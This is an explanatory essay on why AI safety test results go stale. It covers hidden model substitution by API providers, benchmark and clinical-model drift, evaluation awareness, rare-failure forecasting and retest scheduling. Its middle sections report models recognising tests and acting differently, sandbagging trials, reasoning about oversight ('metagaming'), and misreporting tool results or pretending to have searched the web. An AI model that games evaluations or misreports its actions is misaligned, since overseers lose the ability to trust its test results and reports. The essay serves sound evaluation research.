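The most serious gap is that these checks can miss changes that affect only some inputs. Suppose the company removes the assistant's filter in April. The filter never blocked the letter "x", so the reply to "x" stays the same, as do the answers to border inputs and questions about random numbers. Every detector that uses harmless prompts could report no change for months while the assistant answered harmful requests. Similarly, a check through the developer interface can miss a change that affects only the company's own product, as with Claude Code in 2026.

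A fault may also affect only a fraction of requests. Anthropic's routing fault at first affected 0.8 per cent of them, so a check of 15 independent requests would have had an 89 per cent chance of missing the faulty servers. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, examines providers that secretly send 10 per cent of requests to another model. Honest providers also use different settings, and once the researchers allowed for this, an adapted version of model equality testing had no power to detect the substitution with 200 requests. Their own method looks for individual replies that the claimed model would be unlikely to write, which requires access to that model's weights. It detected the main substitutes between 33 and 100 per cent of the time.

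A dishonest provider could also recognise the auditor's prompts and send them to the original model while everyone else gets a cheaper one. Thousands of requests consisting of the letter "x" are easy to spot. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore recommends prompts that look like ordinary use. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, warns that passing an equality test doesn't certify that a provider is serving the right model, because the test covers only the samples it examined.

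The January team can close part of the gap by choosing prompts that suit the claim. Model equality testing works with any prompts, so the saved set could include some of the harmful requests from the original test, sent through the same product that customers use. Removing the filter would then probably change many of the replies. But a check with only 250 harmful requests would probably still miss a rise in failures from none to one in 500.

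## How scores go out of date when the model stays the same

A test score can go out of date even when the model is known not to have changed, because the score also depends on the questions, and their correct answers can change. Suppose an assistant answered 90 per cent of tax questions correctly in January, and the government changed several tax rates in April. If the assistant gives the same answers to the same questions in July, some answers that were correct in January will now be wrong.

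Concept drift is a change in which answer is right for a given input. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs themselves, for example because more self-employed people start using the assistant. Reweighting the old results by type of question can correct for covariate shift but not for concept drift, because it assumes that the failure rate on each type stays the same.

### Predicting a later score from an earlier one

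In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) measured how quickly old questions become less useful as a guide to new ones. They used 12 datasets of dated items, such as questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020 and patents granted from 2006 to 2024. They tested 19 open models, counting six Qwen3 models twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without.

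1. Group the items by year or month.
2. Score each model separately on each group.
3. Use a model's score on one group to predict its score on a later group, and record the error.

The error grew steadily with the time gap between the two groups, so old scores did not suddenly become useless at a particular age. The largest errors grew most. The 90th-percentile error rose by 2.5 percentage points as the gap increased from 1 to 48 months.

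Benchmarks usually pool items from many dates into one average. Thomas and colleagues compared this with several alternatives, including using only the latest score. They also analysed LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems that is regularly extended, using the published results of 28 models on 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

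| Basis of the prediction | 12 datasets, next year | Next month (10 of the 12) | LiveCodeBench, next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier scores | 3.1 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| Latest score alone | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Average with more weight on recent scores | 2.1 | 1.4 | 9.1 |
| Chronos-2, a forecasting model | 1.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

Using the latest score alone reduced the error by about a third for yearly predictions, a fifth for monthly ones and 45.1 per cent on LiveCodeBench. A weighted average did better for monthly predictions on the dated datasets, probably because a single month has fewer items, so its score contains more chance error. Bayesian filtering combines old and new test results for the same reason.

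On the 12 datasets, the improvement is only about one percentage point. That hardly matters to someone checking whether a model is right about 80 per cent of the time, but it can change which of several similar models someone chooses. In one dataset, models assigned scientific papers to subject categories. For each of the 11 years tested, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest average score over all earlier years, but Qwen3 32B with reasoning did best in 10 of the 11 years themselves.

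The effect was much larger on LiveCodeBench. When Thomas and colleagues treated related models as one family, the error in predicting next month's score rose from 8.2 points with a month-old score to 18.7 points with a year-old one. Chance probably accounts for much of the one-month error, because an average month has only about 44 problems, and a score near 50 per cent on that many problems has a standard error of 7.5 points. But chance affects a month-old score as much as a year-old one, so it can't explain the increase.

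Contamination could also explain this, because a model may have seen older problems and their solutions during training, making its older scores too high. To check this, Thomas and colleagues repeated the analysis using only problems released after each model's training data ended. The latest score still reduced the error by 39 per cent compared with the pooled average.

### Which way the score moves

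Older questions gave worse predictions whether performance was rising or falling. Thomas and colleagues also tested two of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. Both did better on news questions from later years but worse on later questions from SCIDOCA, in which a model must identify the paper that a scientific passage cites. One possible reason for the decline is that reference lists grew longer, which would make the task harder because the model chooses from all the papers on the source's list.

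Deducting a few points from every old score would therefore have made the predictions for the news questions worse. A safer approach is to keep the old score as the estimate and widen the range around it, as in the random walk model of drift. Extrapolating a trend is also risky. For yearly predictions, a straight line through the earlier scores had an average error of 2.8 points, while assuming no change from the latest score had an average error of 2.0.

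In all these results, age means the age of the questions. Thomas and colleagues did not test a model, wait and test it again, so they could have run every test in the same week and found the same pattern. If a developer tests a model today on questions from 2023, the score is therefore effectively three years old. Repeating the January questions in July is a good way to check whether the model has changed, but checking whether users now ask different things requires questions from July.

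Most of the dated questions were also older than the models, which had probably seen text from the same years in training. Users' questions always come after the training data, which may make them harder for a model. In a separate experiment, Thomas and colleagues trained small language models on web text from a single year each and tested them on other years. The models predicted text less well the further its year was from their training year, and the decline was greater for later years than for earlier ones. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) similarly reports a widening gap between a model trained once, in January 2012, and one updated every month.

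None of the datasets measures refusals, so an assessor can't apply these error rates to the January test. Harmful requests may change faster than patents or news questions, because people who meet a refusal try other wordings and share the ones that work. Someone could measure this by collecting dated harmful requests and scoring a fixed model on each month's requests separately.

### Fixed models in hospitals

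Medicine has a longer record of how fixed models perform over time, because hospitals have used statistical risk scores for decades and usually learn what happened to each patient. European surgeons developed EuroSCORE in 1999, using the records of 14,781 patients, to predict deaths within 30 days of heart surgery. According to *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery*, its predictions seemed to become less accurate over time, and a new version followed in 2012. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy*, a 2025 review, describes a study that found strong evidence that the performance of five machine-learning models also declined on British heart surgery data from 2012 to 2019.

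A risk model's discrimination and calibration can change separately. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients by risk. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than one who doesn't, so random guessing scores 0.5. Calibration is how well the predicted risks match what happens, for example whether 20 per cent of patients with a predicted risk of 20 per cent have the outcome. If a model overestimates every patient's risk of admission by 5 percentage points, its ranking is unaffected, but a hospital that uses it to plan for 100 patients will prepare five beds too many.

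In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models or the thresholds for acting on their predictions during that time. The calibration slope in the table is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means high predicted risks are too high and low ones too low.

| What the system predicted | AUROC before release | AUROC after the first six months | Slope before release | Slope after the first six months |
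|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Adverse outcomes, from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

In the ward and sepsis systems, calibration had clearly worsened within six months, while AUROC had hardly changed. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would have noticed the decline late.

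Declining calibration was more closely associated with missing and late data, such as laboratory results still pending when the model ran, than with changes in the patients. In the ward and sepsis systems, it was also modestly associated with changes in how common the outcome was. Kopanitsa's study covers one organisation and could show only that these problems occurred together. A model's inputs can also change for technical reasons. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a study of seven Toronto hospitals, found that changes in laboratory tests had shifted the data, along with changes in the kinds of patients and where they came from.

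A model can even get better at ranking cases while its predictions become less useful. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on emergency patients at an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017, then tested it unchanged on records from 2018 to 2023. Its AUROC, which measures ranking, rose from 0.860 to an average of 0.875, but the error in its predicted number of beds rose from almost zero to 7.4 a day.

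The figure for the early years makes the decline look too large, because the model was trained on data from those years. When Williams and colleagues retrained the model every six months, its error still averaged 4.0 beds a day. The error added by not retraining was therefore closer to 3.4 beds a day than to 7.4.

### When the base rate changes

A score can also fall because the outcome has become rarer. The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm to estimate which patients will be admitted to hospital or die within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied its original formula to the records of about 5.5 million veterans a year. They classed the tenth of veterans with the highest estimated risk as high-risk. In 2016, 18.3 per cent of this group were admitted or died within 90 days. By 2020,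 the figure had fallen to 14.3 per cent, and the algorithm wrongly flagged about 18,000 more people than in 2016.

Over the same period, the share of all veterans who had the outcome fell from 3.8 to 3.0 per cent. In both years, about 48 per cent of the veterans who had the outcome were in the high-risk tenth, so the algorithm was about as good at finding them as before. The lower base rate accounts for nearly all of the fall in the high-risk tenth's outcome rate from 18.3 to 14.3 per cent. Even so, anyone who used the 2016 rate to plan care for flagged patients in 2020 would have expected too many of them to need it.

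Kolla and colleagues found no significant change between 2016 and 2018, and they link the later decline to the COVID-19 pandemic. But about two thirds of that decline had already appeared in the scores from December 2019. They measured the outcomes for those scores in March 2020, when the pandemic was only beginning to affect American hospitals.

Some performance measures depend on the base rate and others don't, so it helps to report both kinds. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* describes a model tested on a year of claims. Insurers denied 45 per cent of the claims in the first month and 33 per cent over the full year. The model's precision-recall score, which depends on this base rate, was 0.881 for the first month and 0.777 for the year. Its AUROC, which doesn't, fell by only 0.035.

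### How much of a model needs replacing

*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of Polish intensive care from 2010 to 2020, distinguishes level drift from structural drift. In level drift, the predicted risks are too high or too low overall, but the model still gives each risk factor the right relative weight, so adjusting the baseline risk corrects the predictions. In structural drift, the weights themselves are out of date, and correcting them requires re-estimating the model.

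The study found mostly level drift. After adjustment, 15 of 37 links between a patient's characteristics and the risk of death had changed significantly between periods. These changes partly cancelled out, and the model still ranked later patients about as well as earlier ones. A hospital that looked only at those 15 links might have rebuilt the whole model when a simple correction was enough.

Predictions about the same service can also go out of date in different ways. *Predicting completion and early dropout in routine-care internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy* tested two models on patients from later years. The completion model kept its modest ability to rank patients, and its main error was overestimating how many would finish. The early dropout model ranked patients less well than before, and its predictions were hardly better than giving everyone the average risk.

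Language models showed a similar difference between scores and rankings. In the monthly predictions by Thomas and colleagues, using the latest score instead of the pooled average mostly removed errors that all 19 models shared. If next month's questions are harder for every model, the old scores will be wrong for every model, but the best model may still rank first. A January test could therefore remain a fair guide to which of two assistants refuses more reliably, even after both failure rates have changed.

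Some fixed models' scores fall very little over time. *Predictors of conversion from major depressive disorder to bipolar disorder* reports scores of 0.747 for patients from 2010 to 2015 and 0.741 for those from 2016 to 2019, on a ranking measure similar to AUROC. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, researchers in Hong Kong trained a separate model on each year from 2008 to 2017 and tested them all on patients from 2018. The oldest model had the lowest AUROC, at 0.852, but the 2013 model did slightly better than the 2017 model.

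The training method also affects how much performance a model loses over time. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compared clinical models on patients from a different hospital system. A model trained on a single year's records lost 11.5 per cent of its performance in two years, while one designed to withstand drift lost 2.6 per cent.

These studies can't show how often fixed models degrade, because the models weren't a random sample. Kopanitsa also excluded systems that staff had retrained or adjusted during the study, and those may have been the ones that declined most.

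### Evidence that is old when it appears

Research on generative AI can be out of date by the time it is published. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* examined 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026 and measured how long after the release of its newest model each study was published. The median was 281 days, or about nine months. It was 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints, which researchers post without waiting for peer review. But the newest models in three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 were 455 to 722 days old.

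In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one model already had a successor from the same company. Only seven studies identified a model precisely enough to show which version was tested, and only three clearly repeated any of their tests on a newer model. The audit therefore recommends wording that includes the test date, such as "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%", which will always be true if the test was sound, instead of "Large language models achieve 68%", which may be false by the time it is published.

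The forecasting results fit the audit's argument that a score's age does not measure how much performance has changed, since performance rose on some questions and fell on others. The effect of replacing a model also varies widely. When older models already score almost perfectly on a test, a successor can hardly do better. But on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, OpenAI reported 33.2 per cent for GPT-4o and 74.9 per cent for GPT-5, although the test setup had also changed.

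The audit predicts that rankings, accuracy figures and results on refusal behaviour will go out of date quickly, and that findings about people, such as whether students trust an AI tutor, will last longer. It proposes these categories but has not tested them.

The 40 studies are not a random sample. One researcher selected and coded them with help from GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and all 40 included an OpenAI system, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field. The audit also measured only the age of the models, and a new model can still be tested on old questions. For example, the newest company reports in FinQA, one of the 12 datasets in the forecasting study, date from 2019.

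## When a system behaves differently in tests and in use

Even a new test on new questions can mislead if the assistant behaves differently with testers than with users. This can happen even if the model, instructions and filter are the same as in January and people still ask about the same subjects. Behaviour can also depend on a cue such as the date, and a test without that cue doesn't show how the assistant behaves when the cue is present.

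### What a pass is worth if the system recognises tests

Suppose one in ten assistants is bad, meaning it often gives in to harmful requests from real users. Good assistants always pass the company's tests, and bad ones pass 5 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 assistants, 900 good ones and 5 bad ones pass, so about 0.6 per cent of those that pass are bad.

Suppose instead that bad assistants pass 90 per cent of the time, because they recognise tests and behave well in them. The likelihood ratio of a pass falls from 20 to 1.1. This time 90 bad assistants pass along with the 900 good ones. About 9 per cent of those that pass are bad, so a pass should lower a customer's estimate of the chance that an assistant is bad only from 10 per cent to about 9 per cent.

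Running the same tests again hardly helps, because an assistant that recognises a test today will probably recognise it tomorrow. If each run gave a bad assistant an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, ten clean runs would reduce the share of bad assistants to 3.7 per cent. But the 90 per cent pass rate could instead mean that 895 of every 1,000 bad assistants always recognise this kind of test and pass, while the other 105 pass only 5 per cent of the time. The first run would then catch nearly all of the 105, and later runs would lower the share of bad assistants only from 9.1 per cent to 9.0 per cent.

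A more recent test doesn't help either. A result supports a claim less as it ages, but even a test from this morning has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. A test that bad assistants don't recognise would help. If they pass it only 5 per cent of the time, one more pass reduces the share of bad assistants from 9 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

A model that detects a test can also behave worse during it. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* mentions models that comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences. In that case, the test makes the model look more dangerous than it is in use.

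### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or its belief that it is. The most direct way to measure the ability is to ask the model. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed each transcript to a model and asked up to five questions, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

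Twelve models had AUROC scores from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing scores 0.5. The newest model from each of three companies did better than that company's older ones.

These scores depend on details of the method. Every model that judged the conversations rated those with replies written by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use, so the choice of "real" transcripts can change which model seems most aware. The best questions also differ between models, and using one fixed set lowered some scores by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper limit on awareness, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, and they say nobody has tested that assumption.

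Another method is to read the reasoning that a model writes before its answer and count how often it mentions being in a test. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a survey on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in 10 to 15 per cent of cases in behavioural audits, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for earlier models. Forkast reports that the outside evaluator Apollo Research found such mentions in 16 per cent of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43 per cent from a version of GPT-5.5. A drop like this is hard to interpret, because the newer model may recognise fewer tests or may just mention them less often.

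Researchers with access to a model's internal calculations can look there for awareness of being tested. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) applied linear probes, simple formulas, to the internal values of a Llama model. The probes could distinguish test prompts from real ones, and they correctly classified current safety tests as tests.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared models' internal signals of being tested with what the models write. In each of six open models, a probe at the best-performing layer separated real chats from benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7. But at least 93.9 per cent of each model's outputs showed no sign of awareness of being tested, and such signs were hardly more common where the probe indicated a test. The correlation between the two was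 below 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no higher than with probes using random directions. Real chats and benchmark questions also differ in subject and style, so the probe may partly be detecting those differences.

Reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to rule out that it knows it is being tested, though frequent mentions of testing can still be a reason to doubt the results. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model too often mentioned being tested. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators now need access to models' internals, including the ability to alter them during a test.

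### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test without acting any differently, so the clearest evidence that awareness matters comes from experiments that change whether the model believes it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) measures how far a model's own values bias its answers. When the researchers added a note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation, the bias fell greatly in almost all the models they tried. The note also said that the prompt was designed to test the model's behaviour, so part of the fall may have come from models treating the note as an instruction to be careful.

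Researchers have also suppressed a model's awareness of being tested by altering its internals. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment from the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report released with the model. Anthropic turned down internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, and the model then mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more.

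Other results suggest a weaker effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' statements about being tested have little effect on their behaviour. It also cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. These results may be compatible if a model mentions the test after it has mostly settled on an answer, while an experimenter who adds a note or changes the model's internals influences it earlier.

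OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, which is deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. Apollo gave the model reason to think that high scores might block its release or lead developers to remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, but its reasoning showed at least moderate signs of awareness in 52 per cent of the samples, compared with none in the control condition. It may have answered correctly because it had no tendency to sandbag, or because it realised what the test was for.

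The result in the Bayes example depends on how many bad assistants both recognise the tests and behave better because of it. Suppose all of them recognise the tests but only one in ten acts on it, and the rest pass 5 per cent of the time as before. Bad assistants then pass 14.5 per cent of the time, and about 1.6 per cent of all assistants that pass are bad. A pass is weaker evidence than it would be if no assistant recognised the tests, but still much stronger than in the 9 per cent case. An assessor who knows only that a model recognises nearly every test can't tell which of these cases applies.

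### Rare failures at the scale of use

A test can also mislead about an assistant that behaves identically in tests and in use, because people use it far more than anyone tested it. The January team's clean record puts an upper limit of 0.3 per cent on the failure rate. At a million conversations a day like those in the test, that could mean up to 3,000 failures a day. The team would need about three million clean tests to lower the limit to one failure a day.

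An ordinary test records whether one reply to a request was harmful. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that a reply to the request is harmful, either by sampling many replies or by reading the model's own probabilities. This gives more information about each request, because one that gets a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and one that gets it once in a billion would both look safe in an ordinary test.

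The method then extrapolates from the riskiest requests:

1. Estimate p for each test request.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the share of requests with a score of at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in use, and convert the score back into a probability.

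Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the riskiest 1 per cent each fail at least once in a million attempts, and the riskiest 0.1 per cent at least once in 10,000. Between the riskiest one in 100 requests and the riskiest one in 1,000, the power of ten in the failure odds falls from six to four, or by a third. On the straight line, it falls by another third with every further tenfold step. The worst request in 10,000 should therefore fail about once in 460 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60, even though the team might not have seen any harmful replies in its test.

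The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their settings, including smaller tests, 72 per cent were that close. Some misses were large, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

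The overall risk can be high even when no single request is very dangerous. If 100,000 requests each have a one in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is about 86 per cent.

The forecasts assume that requests in use come from the same source as those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who change their requests in response to refusals. They extrapolated by at most about a thousandfold, whereas a popular assistant may receive billions of requests. Evaluation awareness would add another error. If the model refuses more firmly because it recognises the test, every estimate of p will be too low, and so will the forecast.

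### Replaying real conversations

One way to make a test look like real use is to build it from records of that use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. The procedure has five steps.

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message.
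2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Use another model, with fixed instructions, to count each kind of misbehaviour. Its share of the replies is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The replayed conversations looked like real ones to GPT-5.2. When Williams and colleagues asked it to classify transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9 per cent of those from each kind of conventional evaluation, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations. It recognised the tests from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Replayed conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of real ones on this measure and on two others, which counted how often the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test or discussed the oversight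 process. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, call reasoning about the oversight process metagaming. It occurred in 0.12 per cent of real conversations and in more than 60 per cent of the samples from alignment tests.

The forecasts covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Most forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the observed rates, and the two had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

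| Misbehaviour | Previous model, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched the web. The forecast for it was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error of all.

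The researchers compared their simulation with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's existing tests, made up of prompts that had caused trouble for earlier models. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by at least half. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the existing tests did so in 7.

The second was to assume that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the previous one, which applies the persistence assumption to a change of model. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but did no better overall. It was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by at least half, but nobody knows before release which rates will change. The high correlation is also less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the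 published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing the previous model's rates.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's conversations through GPT-5.4. The rates should have matched those in real use, but some were far off. Most of the largest errors therefore came from differences between the simulation and the real service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers say they have since fixed what they think was the main cause, a difference in the systems used to generate replies.

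Their data are also relevant to how long a measured rate stays valid. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than between releases. OpenAI changed system prompts and other settings during those weeks, so the data don't show how much an unchanged system varies. A customer who knows only the release name would still face this variation.

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and services that may have changed, and a new model can't safely act on live systems during a test. The researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses, with access to the original code and records of earlier responses. A model asked to pick the real transcript from each pair of real and simulated ones was wrong 49.5 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. It was wrong only 11.6 per cent of the time when the imitating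 model had no access to the code or records.

Outsiders can use a weaker version of this method. Relying on public ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is still accurate enough to show roughly which problems are common.

The method produces only the next reply, so it can't show how a whole conversation would develop, although simulating more turns brought no clear improvement in early trials. It excludes business customers, conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI use their data. Old conversations also lack the requests people will make only once a new feature exists. The counts depend on a model that relies partly on reading the new model's reasoning, which would fail if that reasoning stopped revealing what the new model was doing.

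The most serious gap in simulated testing is that it can miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. If people hold a million conversations a day, it will happen about every ten days. Williams and colleagues suggest including more of the conversations likely to cause trouble and correcting the rates afterwards, but they still recommend separate stress tests for catastrophic failures.

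### Scoring the people who make the forecasts

A forecast of this kind can be publicly shown to be wrong, so people can judge the forecaster as well as the model. Alan Chan's 2024 paper *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* proposes a similar exercise called a prediction evaluation, in which a developer who has tested a model must predict the results of other tests before anyone runs them. A regulator could run such an evaluation.

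1. Design new tests that cover the same kind of task as the developer's own, with more varied inputs.
2. Describe them in detail, but prevent the developer from running them.
3. Ask the developer to predict whether the model will succeed at each one.
4. Run the tests and count the correct predictions.

Someone who does little better than chance probably doesn't understand how far the original results carry over. The regulator could then ask for more tests, require closer monitoring or block the release.

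Chan raises some objections to his own proposal. A developer who is unsure how far its test results carry over could run more tests instead of making predictions. Perhaps nobody can predict results well, and then the scores wouldn't distinguish careful developers from careless ones. If the regulator punishes underestimates of danger more than overestimates, developers have a reason to exaggerate the danger, so Chan suggests also grading the arguments behind their predictions.

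A score also needs a baseline. If a model succeeds at 95 per cent of the tasks, someone who always predicts success will be right 95 per cent of the time. Chan suggests comparing the developer with people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size. Researchers similarly compared deployment simulation with the previous model's rates, and it did not do better overall. Without that comparison, a correlation of 0.91 would have looked like proof of a deep understanding of the new model.

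A developer could correctly predict the result of every new test and still be wrong about real use, if the model recognises those tests too. Scoring the predictions against real conversations avoids this problem, but the developer can do this only after people have started using the model.

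## Deciding when to test again

The assistant will eventually need to be tested again. The January team could repeat its test on fixed dates, such as every four months, or after certain events, such as a new model or a rewritten system prompt. Both are retest triggers, which are stated events or elapsed times after which an old result no longer counts without new testing.

### The interval that costs least

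Frequent tests are expensive, but rare tests leave harmful changes undetected for longer. Let c be the cost of one test, λ the change rate, and L the loss per year while a change remains undetected. A test every T years costs c/T a year. A change is equally likely to happen at any point between two tests, so it goes undetected for T/2 on average and causes a loss of LT/2. With λ changes a year, the total yearly cost is

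c/T + λLT/2

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative, −c/T² + λL/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

T = √(2c/(λL))

Suppose a full test costs $20,000 and an undetected change causes losses of $500,000 a year. We can set λ to 0.86 a year, the average rate of suspected changes among the 189 monitored endpoints. The cheapest interval is then √(40,000/430,000) = 0.305 years, or about 3.7 months. At that interval, tests and undetected changes each cost about $65,600 a year, for a total of $131,000. Testing every month would cost $258,000 a year, and testing once a year would cost $235,000.

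The interval doesn't have to be exact, because doubling or halving it raises the total cost by only 25 per cent. A rough estimate of λ is therefore good enough. The interval is inversely proportional to the square root of λ, so an estimate four times too high only halves the interval.

The formula assumes that every test finds any change and that the company then repairs the system at once. It also assumes that λT is small, because it counts a second change before the next test as a separate loss even though the system has already changed. Here λT is 0.26, and without this simplification the result is 4.0 months instead of 3.7.

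The assumption that tests find every change matters more. If each test has an independent 50 per cent chance of missing a change, the average time before detection triples, from T/2 to 3T/2, and the cheapest interval falls to 2.1 months. If the test can't detect a certain kind of change, testing more often won't help find it.

λ should also include only the changes that cause the loss L. The rate of 0.86 covers suspected changes of every kind, many of them probably harmless. If one in ten is harmful, λ is 0.086 and the cheapest interval is 11.6 months.

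### Intervals based on an acceptable risk

L is often hard to put a price on, especially when the harm is an injury or a death. People in fields with long experience of retesting usually choose an acceptable level of risk instead, and calculate the interval from that.

Laboratories calibrate an instrument by comparing it with a more accurate one. A laboratory might want a share R of its instruments to be still within tolerance when their next calibration is due. If instruments go out of tolerance at a constant rate λ, the survival function at time T has to equal R, so

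exp(−λT) = R, or T = −ln R/λ

Suppose 10 per cent of a laboratory's thermometers are out of tolerance after a year, so λ is 0.105. To keep 95 per cent of them within tolerance until the next calibration, the laboratory has to recalibrate every 5.8 months. With the endpoints' rate of 0.86, the same target would require a test every 22 days. The 3.7-month interval from the cost formula would leave only 77 per cent of endpoints unchanged at the next test.

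A laboratory rarely knows λ for a particular instrument, so it starts with a reasonable guess and revises it. The International Organization of Legal Metrology's *Guidelines for the determination of calibration intervals of measuring instruments* (2007) lists several methods for this. In the staircase method, the laboratory lengthens the next interval if the instrument is well within tolerance and shortens it if the instrument is outside tolerance. In the control chart method, it plots successive results, which can reveal drift before the instrument goes out of tolerance. A 2022 edition replaced these guidelines. GSO's *Guidelines for the determination of recalibration intervals of measuring equipment* (2025), the Gulf states' version of the new edition, also applies to manufacturers and to bodies that inspect or certify products.

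A control chart would suit an assistant's test scores. The staircase method is riskier because it uses past stability to predict future stability. A thermometer that has been stable for five years is still the same thermometer, but a company can replace the model behind an assistant overnight.

Safety equipment raises a different problem, since it may sit unused for years. If a valve that should shut off gas in an emergency gets stuck, nobody finds out until an emergency or a deliberate check, called a proof test. The standard IEC 61508 therefore limits the average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the equipment doesn't work when someone needs it. The valve has a chance of about λT of failing between two proof tests, and if it does, it stays broken for half the interval on average. The average probability of failure on demand is therefore about

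λT/2

The cost formula multiplies this same probability by L. If valves fail at a rate of 0.02 a year and the operator tests them annually, the probability is 1 per cent. The second of the standard's four safety levels requires less than 1 per cent, so annual testing is not quite enough. The operator could meet the requirement by testing every six months, which reduces the probability to 0.5 per cent.

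Engineers also allow for faults that the proof test can't find. Suppose the annual test reveals 90 per cent of faults and the rest remain until the operator replaces the valve after ten years. The average probability of failure on demand is then

0.9 × 0.02 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 0.02 × 10/2 = 0.009 + 0.010 = 1.9%

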